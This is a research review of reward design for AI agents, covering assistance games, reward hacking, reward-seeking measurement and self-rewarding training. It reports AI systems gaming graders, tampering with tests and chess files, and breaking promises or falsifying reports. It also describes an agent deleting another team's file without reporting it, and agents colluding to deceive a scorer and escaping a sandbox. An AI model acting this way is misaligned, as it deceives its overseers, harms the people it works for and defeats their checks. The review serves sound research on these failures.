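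To be safe, the learning process must therefore be uninfluenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into one that is. They compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect that reward, but one told to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour can write its own. The third instruction is to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

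The price is flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is awkward for Russell's approach, which is attractive largely because people can correct the agent as they go. (An agent that can rewrite its own reward function has no need to rig anything.)

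Assistance games avoid rigging in theory, because the human's objective, θ, is fixed before play begins and the robot only updates its beliefs about it. But those updates are only as good as the robot's model of people. If the model treats a "yes" given out of fear as sincere, the robot can gain by frightening people into agreeing.

### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan around everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. Even so, the games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals.

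Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created a game based on the video game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house and an assistant tries to help without having seen the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then adapted AlphaZero, adding predictions of the goal and of the person's next action so that the assistant could plan without knowing either.

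With a simulated partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the others.

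These results show that the approach can work with a huge number of goals, but each goal was a definite blueprint, and the training program could compare every block with it. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the approach with a full system trained on human feedback, which would have been hard to adapt to the game. They suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. The chatbot would then get no reward for fooling the user, but it might learn to fool the judge.

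*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who start without a common language and play many rounds. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems thought to be hard. The assistant in this model sees the reward after every round, but a real assistant would seldom have such a reliable signal.

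### People who are irrational, divided or easily influenced

Everything an agent learns this way depends on its model of how people behave, and simple models predict behaviour poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues modelled players of a building game as reward maximisers. These models predicted individual actions badly, and they finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. The best models combined planning with imitation of recorded players, but such recordings are much easier to collect for a building game than for a person's life.

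*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats each person as a combination of tastes and a tendency to make mistakes. An agent may not be able to tell the two apart from behaviour alone. Someone who keeps missing the gym may dislike exercise or be bad at getting out of bed, and a helpful agent would treat these cases very differently.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, which is that assistance games turn facts about how people behave into standards for how an AI should behave, and assume that each person has a true utility function. If some values can't be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no such function exists. Assistance games let the agent be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether the person has one. This is the problem of completeness again, and more data about the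 person won't solve it.

The basic game also includes only one person. Suppose three people share a home and want it at 18, 20 and 22 degrees. If an agent averages their requests, it sets 20, but the third person can get 22 by asking for 28. Taking the middle request would remove this incentive when the only choice is a single temperature, but most choices are more complicated. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which broad classes of voting rules with three or more options can be manipulated unless one voter decides everything. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves a similar result for combining people's judgements, under a few conditions of fairness and consistency. An agent serving several people therefore can't assume that what they tell it is sincere, although neither result shows that cheating is easy.

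Finally, the agent can change people's preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, but only on a schedule fixed before play. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist if preferences can respond to what has happened so far. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most deployed systems will change what people want, whether or not anyone intends it, and that leaving this out of the model doesn't solve the problem. Garber and colleagues cite work showing that an agent in an assistance game can have an incentive to tamper with what people see.

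Under the counterfactual remedy, the agent would pursue what people would have wanted if the agent had not been there. This removes its incentive to manipulate them, but it would also have to ignore any change of mind that came from telling people something true.

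## Whether a reward fixed from outside keeps an agent on its intended task

Assistance games are still mostly a research topic. Today's AI agents learned largely from rewards fixed by someone else, so there is much more evidence about how well that approach works. Some of it concerns rewards that reinforce the wrong behavior. The rest concerns agents that learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, which can happen even when the reward looks fine.

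### When a reward can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* turns the idea of reward hacking into a formal definition. Let J_true(π) be the average return of a policy π under the reward the designer really wants, and J_written(π) its average return under the reward she wrote down. The written reward is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_written(π′) > J_written(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

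In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the result worse. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. Policy π repairs the program and passes nine tests out of ten. Policy π′ rewrites the tests so that they always pass, which scores ten out of ten but repairs nothing. The existence of these two policies makes the reward hackable, even if no agent ever finds π′.

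The paper proves that very few written rewards are unhackable. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that pick actions at random with any probabilities, a useful written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This is because a policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums do not rise in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy will raise one and lower the other. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

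So designers should assume that a reward for a complicated task can be hacked. But the definition doesn't cover how likely an agent is to find the bad policy or how much harm that policy does, and both matter more in practice than whether such a policy exists.

### How often agents cheat

In 2025, Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they cannot beat. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. Because the models could not win fairly, these percentages are a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary work. The results do show that a model may interpret an instruction to win more literally than the user intended.

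Training against a fixed reward can make such behaviour more common. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares a model before and after training on tasks where breaking a rule increases the reward. In one task, the reward counted verified work. After training, the model did more real work, but it also broke the rules much more often when they restricted which resources it could use. In another task, the reward depended on reports about repairs. The reported score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. A designer could fix the first reward by penalising unauthorised use, but the second needs a better way of measuring repairs, because the model had learned to influence the measurement.

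The broadest comparison of finished models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page, and the others come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

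| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

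The results at the top of the table support designer-fixed rewards. An agent that cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred is mostly doing what people asked, even though its rewards were almost certainly hackable under the theorem. Differences between models from the same company are also encouraging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating, although the tracker doesn't include what they changed.

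The exact order near the top is less certain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. That interval is far too narrow to explain the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

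A low rate can also mean that the testers missed some of the cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses a language model to search records of agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may overlook some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This method doesn't cover other loopholes that an agent might find.

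Agents that behave well alone may cheat in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, including types of agents that rarely cheated alone. 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

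The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, so testing one agent at a time may underestimate how much the agents will cheat in use. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

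### Doing the right thing because the grader likes it

A cheating rate measures how often an agent cheats, not why. Reward hacking is a behaviour and reward-seeking is a motive, and either can occur without the other. A model might have picked up the habit of skipping difficult tests without ever representing a grader, in which case it hacks the reward without seeking it. Another model might think about the grader constantly, conclude that it rewards honest work, and work honestly. That model seeks reward without hacking, and it could do very well on Gray Swan's benchmark.

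To tell such models apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about the grader and tests whether its behaviour changes too. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, produced the promise-breaking results described in the first section.

Telling the model what the grader wants isn't reliable, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user's way. So the researchers used training to instil the belief. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred and never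 showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could then have copied the behaviour without caring about the grader.

Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension". Neither is more correct. If the documents said only that the grader favors comprehensions, a model that started using them might be aiming for a higher grade, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. To rule out the second explanation, the documents also said that another authority called for the opposite style. This authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law.

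Two copies of the model then learned opposite stories. In one, the grader G prefers a feature f and the other authority D prefers its opposite, written ¬f. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where rate_f is how often a copy's code contains the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero.

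Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before averaging across features and tests. Otherwise, a habit already near 0% or 100% would seem unaffected because its rate had little room to change. In log-odds, a rise from 50% to 60% is about as large as one from 98% to 98.7%.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed it. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. Those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints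 had only become better at absorbing documents.

The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise test. The evidence was mixed on two of the other main tests, and the researchers don't know why.

The honesty tests used the same design with higher stakes. The documents described tasks blocked by a rule, with a grader that rewarded either secretly breaking the rule or admitting failure. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the job. The percentages in the first section differ by 78 percentage points for the late checkpoint and 16 for the early one.

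Telling the late checkpoint that the grader rewarded finishing the job changed very little, because it was already breaking its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty made a large difference. It then kept its promise, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the job finished. So reward-seeking can make a model more or less honest, depending on what it thinks will score well. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

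### Does the grader gap measure what it should?

Nobody knows the true motives of o3, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose training they knew more about. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. But on the three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well.

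A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded them for any code that passed its tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b sought reward more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught these models more than how to edit them.

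These results still call for caution because the upward trend comes from a single training run and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results. If a new model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model wasn't reward-seeking or the documents hadn't worked. A developer therefore can't yet use the method to certify that a model is free of reward-seeking.

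The documents may also bias the model toward the grader. An automatic grader could plausibly reward single quotation marks, but it would be odd for OpenAI's leadership to have a strict policy on them. A model might therefore discount the claim about the policy and follow the grader. The researchers point out that a bias like this can't explain why the gap grew, because every checkpoint saw the same documents. That is mostly convincing, although a more capable checkpoint might also be better at spotting an implausible policy.

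The method also measures only behaviour and doesn't identify what inside the network produces it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which provides some evidence on this. Anthropic found internal signals that distinguish environments that are easy to exploit from ones that are not. When its researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

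### Good behaviour can spread too

Better rewards may help with both problems. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI could train a model to behave well in some situations and have it behave well in others too. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. For example, a model might have to admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of computing power.

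The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking unlike anything in that training. In a stricter version, the extra training used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests of reward hacking and deception outside health. When the training instead left out health and science, the model still improved on health questions marked against criteria written by doctors.

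Prompts to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on the trained model than on the comparison model, while prompts asking for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. The trained model also resisted later training on bad medical advice, but this comparison is weaker because the other model in it had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the difference.

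This is the best evidence in favour of fixed rewards, because the designer's biggest practical difficulty is that no one can write a reward for every situation an agent will meet. Designers don't need to do so if honesty learned in conversations about health carries over to programming.

An earlier Anthropic study had less success with a model that had already learned to cheat. The Decoder reports that after standard training with human feedback, the model seemed well behaved in chat but still misbehaved when programming. Anthropic then tried telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was allowed, so that it would not associate cheating with being bad. Højmark and colleagues note that this technique helps only partly. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but it may well be easier to build good habits early than to correct bad ones in every setting.

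### When nobody is grading

The low cheating rates and the results on beneficial traits cannot show how a model behaves when no grader is present, because a grader produced all of those scores. A reward-seeking model that recognises or suspects a test has an incentive to do well on it. Its scores could therefore match an honest model's on all 53 of OpenAI's benchmarks and all 25 of Gray Swan's scenarios, yet the two might still behave differently on a task they believe nobody will check.

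The grader gap doesn't settle this either. It shows how a model responds to different beliefs about what a grader rewards, not what the model does when it believes there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues worry about that case because a reward-seeker without a grader has lost what kept its behaviour close to what developers intended. It might carry on out of habit, but what it would do is an open question.

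*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) gives a reason to expect training to favour rule-breaking that goes unnoticed. A policy that always obeys a rule and one that obeys only when someone would notice a violation earn the same reward wherever trainers would notice. Where they wouldn't, the second policy can break the rule and collect a reward that the first gives up. So training never favours the policy that always obeys, and it favours the other one whenever supervision has gaps and breaking the rule earns more reward. Repeated rounds of training make this worse, because they remove the violations that people notice and keep rewarding those they miss. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) also analyses how optimising a reward can favour undetected violations.

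This argument concerns incentives, and a model doesn't necessarily learn everything that training would reward. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* accepts that "always obey" has the advantage of being the simpler rule. But even before reinforcement learning begins, language models can often tell when they are being watched, so they already have the skill that the conditional rule requires. Which rule a model learns probably depends on how many violations trainers miss and on whether good conduct spreads to unwatched situations as readily as it spread from health to programming. The benchmarks can't measure this second factor.

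All this weakens the main argument for fixed rewards, that people can find and correct a faulty term. Someone has to notice the fault first. In its alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the agent can't solve without going out of bounds.

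## Whether self-assessment tells an agent anything it did not already know

An agent could grade some of its own work that nobody else checks. But the same network would produce both the work and the grade, so if it gets a problem wrong, its grade may well be wrong too. Training on that grade would make the mistake more frequent. Researchers have studied this mostly in mathematics and programming, where they can withhold the true answers during training and use them afterwards to test whether the model improved.

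### Rewards for confidence and agreement

The simplest self-generated rewards measure how concentrated a language model's next-token probabilities are across its vocabulary. Write p_t for the probabilities at step t, y_t for the token the model produced, and T for the length of the answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compare several such rewards, including these:

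- *Self-certainty*: r = (1/T) Σ D_KL(U ‖ p_t), the average distance between the model's probabilities and U, which makes every token equally likely.
- *Token entropy*: r = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t), which is highest when the model has little doubt about each next token.
- *Trajectory-level entropy*: r = (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t), the average log-probability of the tokens the model produced.

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. A model that gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would receive a self-certainty reward of about 0.74 bits, and one that gave them 0.5 each would receive a reward of zero.

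*Majority voting* scores solutions only by their final answers. The model solves the same problem several times, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. If four of eight solutions end in 12, three in 15 and one in 20, the four ending in 12 each get a reward of 1.

None of these formulas uses the correct answer, so a model that is highly confident that 7 × 8 is 54 gets the same reward as one that is equally confident that it is 56.

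### How voting sharpens a model's first preference

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where majority voting leads. In each round, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_old)

where π_old is the policy at the start of the round and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. At the best trade-off, r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_old(y)] is the same for every solution y. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from one solution to another would raise the total. Rearranging gives

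π(y) = π_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the reward is 1 for solutions with the majority answer and 0 for the rest, the majority's solutions all gain the same factor, e^(1/β). If the majority answer starts with a share p of the probability, its new share is

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β = 1 and the most common answer is wrong:

| Round | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer | All other answers |
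|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The model began with a near tie and ended up giving the wrong answer almost every time. If the correct answer had started at 40% instead, the model's accuracy on this problem would have risen to 93% by the same arithmetic. That would help anyone who asks the model only once, but a vote over the original model's answers would already have picked the correct one.

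The calculation assumes that the majority answer never changes and that training reaches the optimum in every round. In practice, each round takes a single step and gets only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the majority's share still approaches 1 as long as the steps don't become negligibly small. They checked this on four problems, with 1,024 solutions per problem at each step. The majority answers began with shares of 7% to 15%, and all passed 98% within 50 steps without losing their lead. With eight solutions, a more typical number, chance can change which answer wins. The full proof covers only majority voting. For most confidence rewards they give a sketch, and self-certainty needs a separate argument because it doesn't always give a higher reward to a more probable answer.

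The derivation measures the penalty from the previous round. If the penalty were measured from the original model, the majority's share would stop at 0.64 in this example. He and colleagues tried that kind of penalty with β = 0.005, and it delayed the model's decline by only about 40 steps. This is probably because the majority's factor in the formula is e^200 at that value, so the penalty has almost no effect.

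Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem either. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error, which are sampling noise, which shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows, and a model's bias towards the wrong answer. If a problem has two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, a vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can generally detect this bias without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority looks like a decisive right one. Their method therefore deals only with the noise, by training more cautiously on problems where the votes are split.

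### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, once with the true answers and once with majority votes. At first, training with votes matched or beat training with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of votes, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

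They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the solution with the highest reward was usually correct.

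The rewards fail in different ways. One reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes this bias, but the model learned to raise the average by repeating predictable text. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

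On programming problems, Jin and colleagues found the same rise and fall, with a different mix of symptoms. Training with token entropy as the reward reached 16.6% on a coding benchmark at step 30, while training against real test cases reached 15.4% at step 100. But results for all the confidence rewards then levelled off or declined. Self-certainty, which had been one of the more durable rewards in the maths experiments, fell furthest, to 9.3% by step 200. Answers became more repetitive and shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, even though these rewards average over length. Jin and colleagues also found that warming up with self-certainty before training with real tests gave no significant advantage over starting with the tests.

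### How much depends on the model

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two most popular rewards, self-certainty and majority voting, on Qwen and Llama models with problems in maths, science and graph puzzles. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for a Qwen model that already had extra training in maths. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

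Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama model on 43,500 maths problems with written-out reasoning, and afterwards it did improve under majority voting. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help, while adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text to the reasoning data made the gains larger. Because the researchers had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, the model had received outside information about correctness before it started voting, and voting helped it use that information.

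He and colleagues found similar differences. A basic Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model previously trained on reasoning stayed stable throughout. Larger models did not always last longer, since Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse when voting set the reward also gained more from training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of whether a model is worth training. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the true ones.

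### How training on wrong answers can help

He and colleagues found that training a model by majority vote can make its single answers more accurate than the original model's majority vote. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model by voting on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, and its single answers were then right 68.1% of the time. The original model's vote over 1,024 solutions was right on 50.8% of the problems. If sharpening worked on each problem separately, training could not have beaten that vote, so the model must have learned something on some problems that helped it with others.

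Even rewarding wrong answers can improve a model's performance on other problems. He et al. picked six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained the model on one at a time. The model then correctly answered two problems that it had not trained on and had previously got wrong. They also trained it on 32 problems chosen so that almost every majority answer was wrong, and its scores on two competitions still rose.

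*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A training step adds up the changes from a batch of problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. Changes that many problems have in common add up in full. Errors specific to each problem point in unrelated directions, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of problems. Suppose each of 256 problems contributes 1 unit in a common, useful direction and 5 units of error in an unrelated direction. The useful part adds up to 256 units and the errors to only about 5 × √256 = 80.

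In the models the researchers measured, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from the other problems in the batch. In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and the researchers estimate that the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the average update under various rewards with its direction under true labels, to show that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative score means training pushes the model away from the true-label direction. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

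| Reward | Solutions graded wrongly | Match with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |

Flipping a random fraction ε of the labels scales the average update by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% leaves an update 40% as large that still points in the right direction. Flips that follow a rule, such as favouring short solutions, don't cancel out because they bias the update the same way on every problem. Self-certainty has a milder form of this fault because it consistently favours confident-sounding solutions.

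The model also improved on problems outside its training set. Its majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems at the start, and after 20 training steps it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance changes in the vote would produce. Training with true answers still improved the model more. On the full test of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with voting raised it to 77.2%.

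Cancellation can't explain all of He and colleagues' results. When a model trains on one problem at a time, the batch contains no other problems to cancel the error, and in the set of 32, the majority answer was almost never correct, so it gave little useful direction. A more modest explanation is that training improved general habits, such as stating a final answer in the expected format. He and colleagues cite work that attributes early gains to this. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models, which both groups trained, improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the gains from self-grading may therefore have little to do with the grades.

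### Why more problems make collapse more likely

Surprisingly, He and colleagues found that training on fewer problems was safer. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Voting on the 40 problems of a single competition also improved the model without a collapse. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise a few dozen answers without changing much else, and their model had indeed changed very little after 600 steps on 32 problems. Voting is therefore fairly safe for adapting a model to a small set of problems, though it may still entrench wrong answers to some of them.

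Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size as a race. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−", and the model's leaning on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv

A positive z_i favours "+". The number u_i belongs to that problem alone, whereas v is a habit that affects every problem, such as a preference for a particular answer. The coupling λ measures how strongly the habit affects each problem. If p is the probability of "+" and the model votes with three samples, the average push on z_i is proportional to

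F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so on each problem the agent moves towards the answer it already gives more often. If p is above one half on half the problems and below it on the rest, their effects on the shared habit cancel.

Now suppose chance moves the habit slightly towards "+". The agent becomes more confident on problems leaning towards "+", so they push the habit harder, and less confident on those leaning towards "−", so they push more weakly. The pushes no longer cancel, and the habit grows. This happens only while the agent is undecided on the problems, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, extra confidence weakens the push and the habit shrinks.

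The outcome depends on whether the problems become decided before the habit takes over. With N problems, each problem's own number receives 1/N of the training signal, but the habit receives signals from all of them. Adding problems therefore keeps each one undecided for longer and gives the habit more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

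where δ is the size of the initial disturbance, F(a) is the push at the problems' initial confidence a, and F* is the largest possible push. Doubling the coupling cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In one set of simulations it was about 536. Above it, the voting reward went to almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the model gave every problem the same answer. The figure is close to He and colleagues' threshold, but that is no evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the coupling instead of measuring it in a language model.

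Better evidence comes from a small neural network that Ding trained to say which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Ding built one version with no tendency that could push all its answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added such a tendency back, collapse returned, and a strong enough tendency caused it in almost every run. The theory predicted less well which ordinary networks would fail. One network it rated as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

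Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced overall. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because a different shared habit replaced it. Ding did not test pretrained language models, which presumably have many such habits.

Ding's account is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors within a batch mostly cancel. The cancellation is not perfect, and Wilson and colleagues saw errors build up slightly faster than chance over nine steps. Their runs lasted about 20 steps. Collapse often takes hundreds, which gives a small shared error time to grow.

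### Anchoring the vote to a slower copy

In ordinary voting, the model that learns from the votes also casts all of them, so a mistake in one round affects the next. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, try to weaken this loop by giving some of the votes to a second copy of the model that changes slowly. After each step, the copy's parameters become

θ_slow ← m·θ_slow + (1 − m)·θ_current

At m = 0.99, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current model with each step, so it takes about 69 steps to close half of a fixed gap. A quarter of the votes come from the copy, and only the current model is trained on the result. Bai and colleagues also add a filter that discards unusually confident solutions before the vote, to keep the model from settling on one answer too early.

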